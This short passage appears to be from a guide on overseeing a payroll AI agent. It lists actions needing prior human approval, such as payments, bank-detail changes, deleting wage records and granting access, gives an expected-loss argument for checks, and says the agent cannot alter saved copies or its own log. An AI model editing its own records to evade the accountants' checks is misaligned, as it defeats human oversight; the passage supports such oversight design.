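Some actions need a person's approval before the agent carries them out, because a later review could only record the damage. They include sending the payments, changing an employee's bank details, deleting wage records and giving anyone new access to the file. If the agent enters a wrong account number once in 100 changes, and each mistake would send $3,000 to a stranger, an unchecked change has an expected loss of up to $30, while a check costs $10. The agent should also need approval to edit the contractual rates,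 and it should have no way to alter the saved copies or its own log, because the accountants check its work against them.
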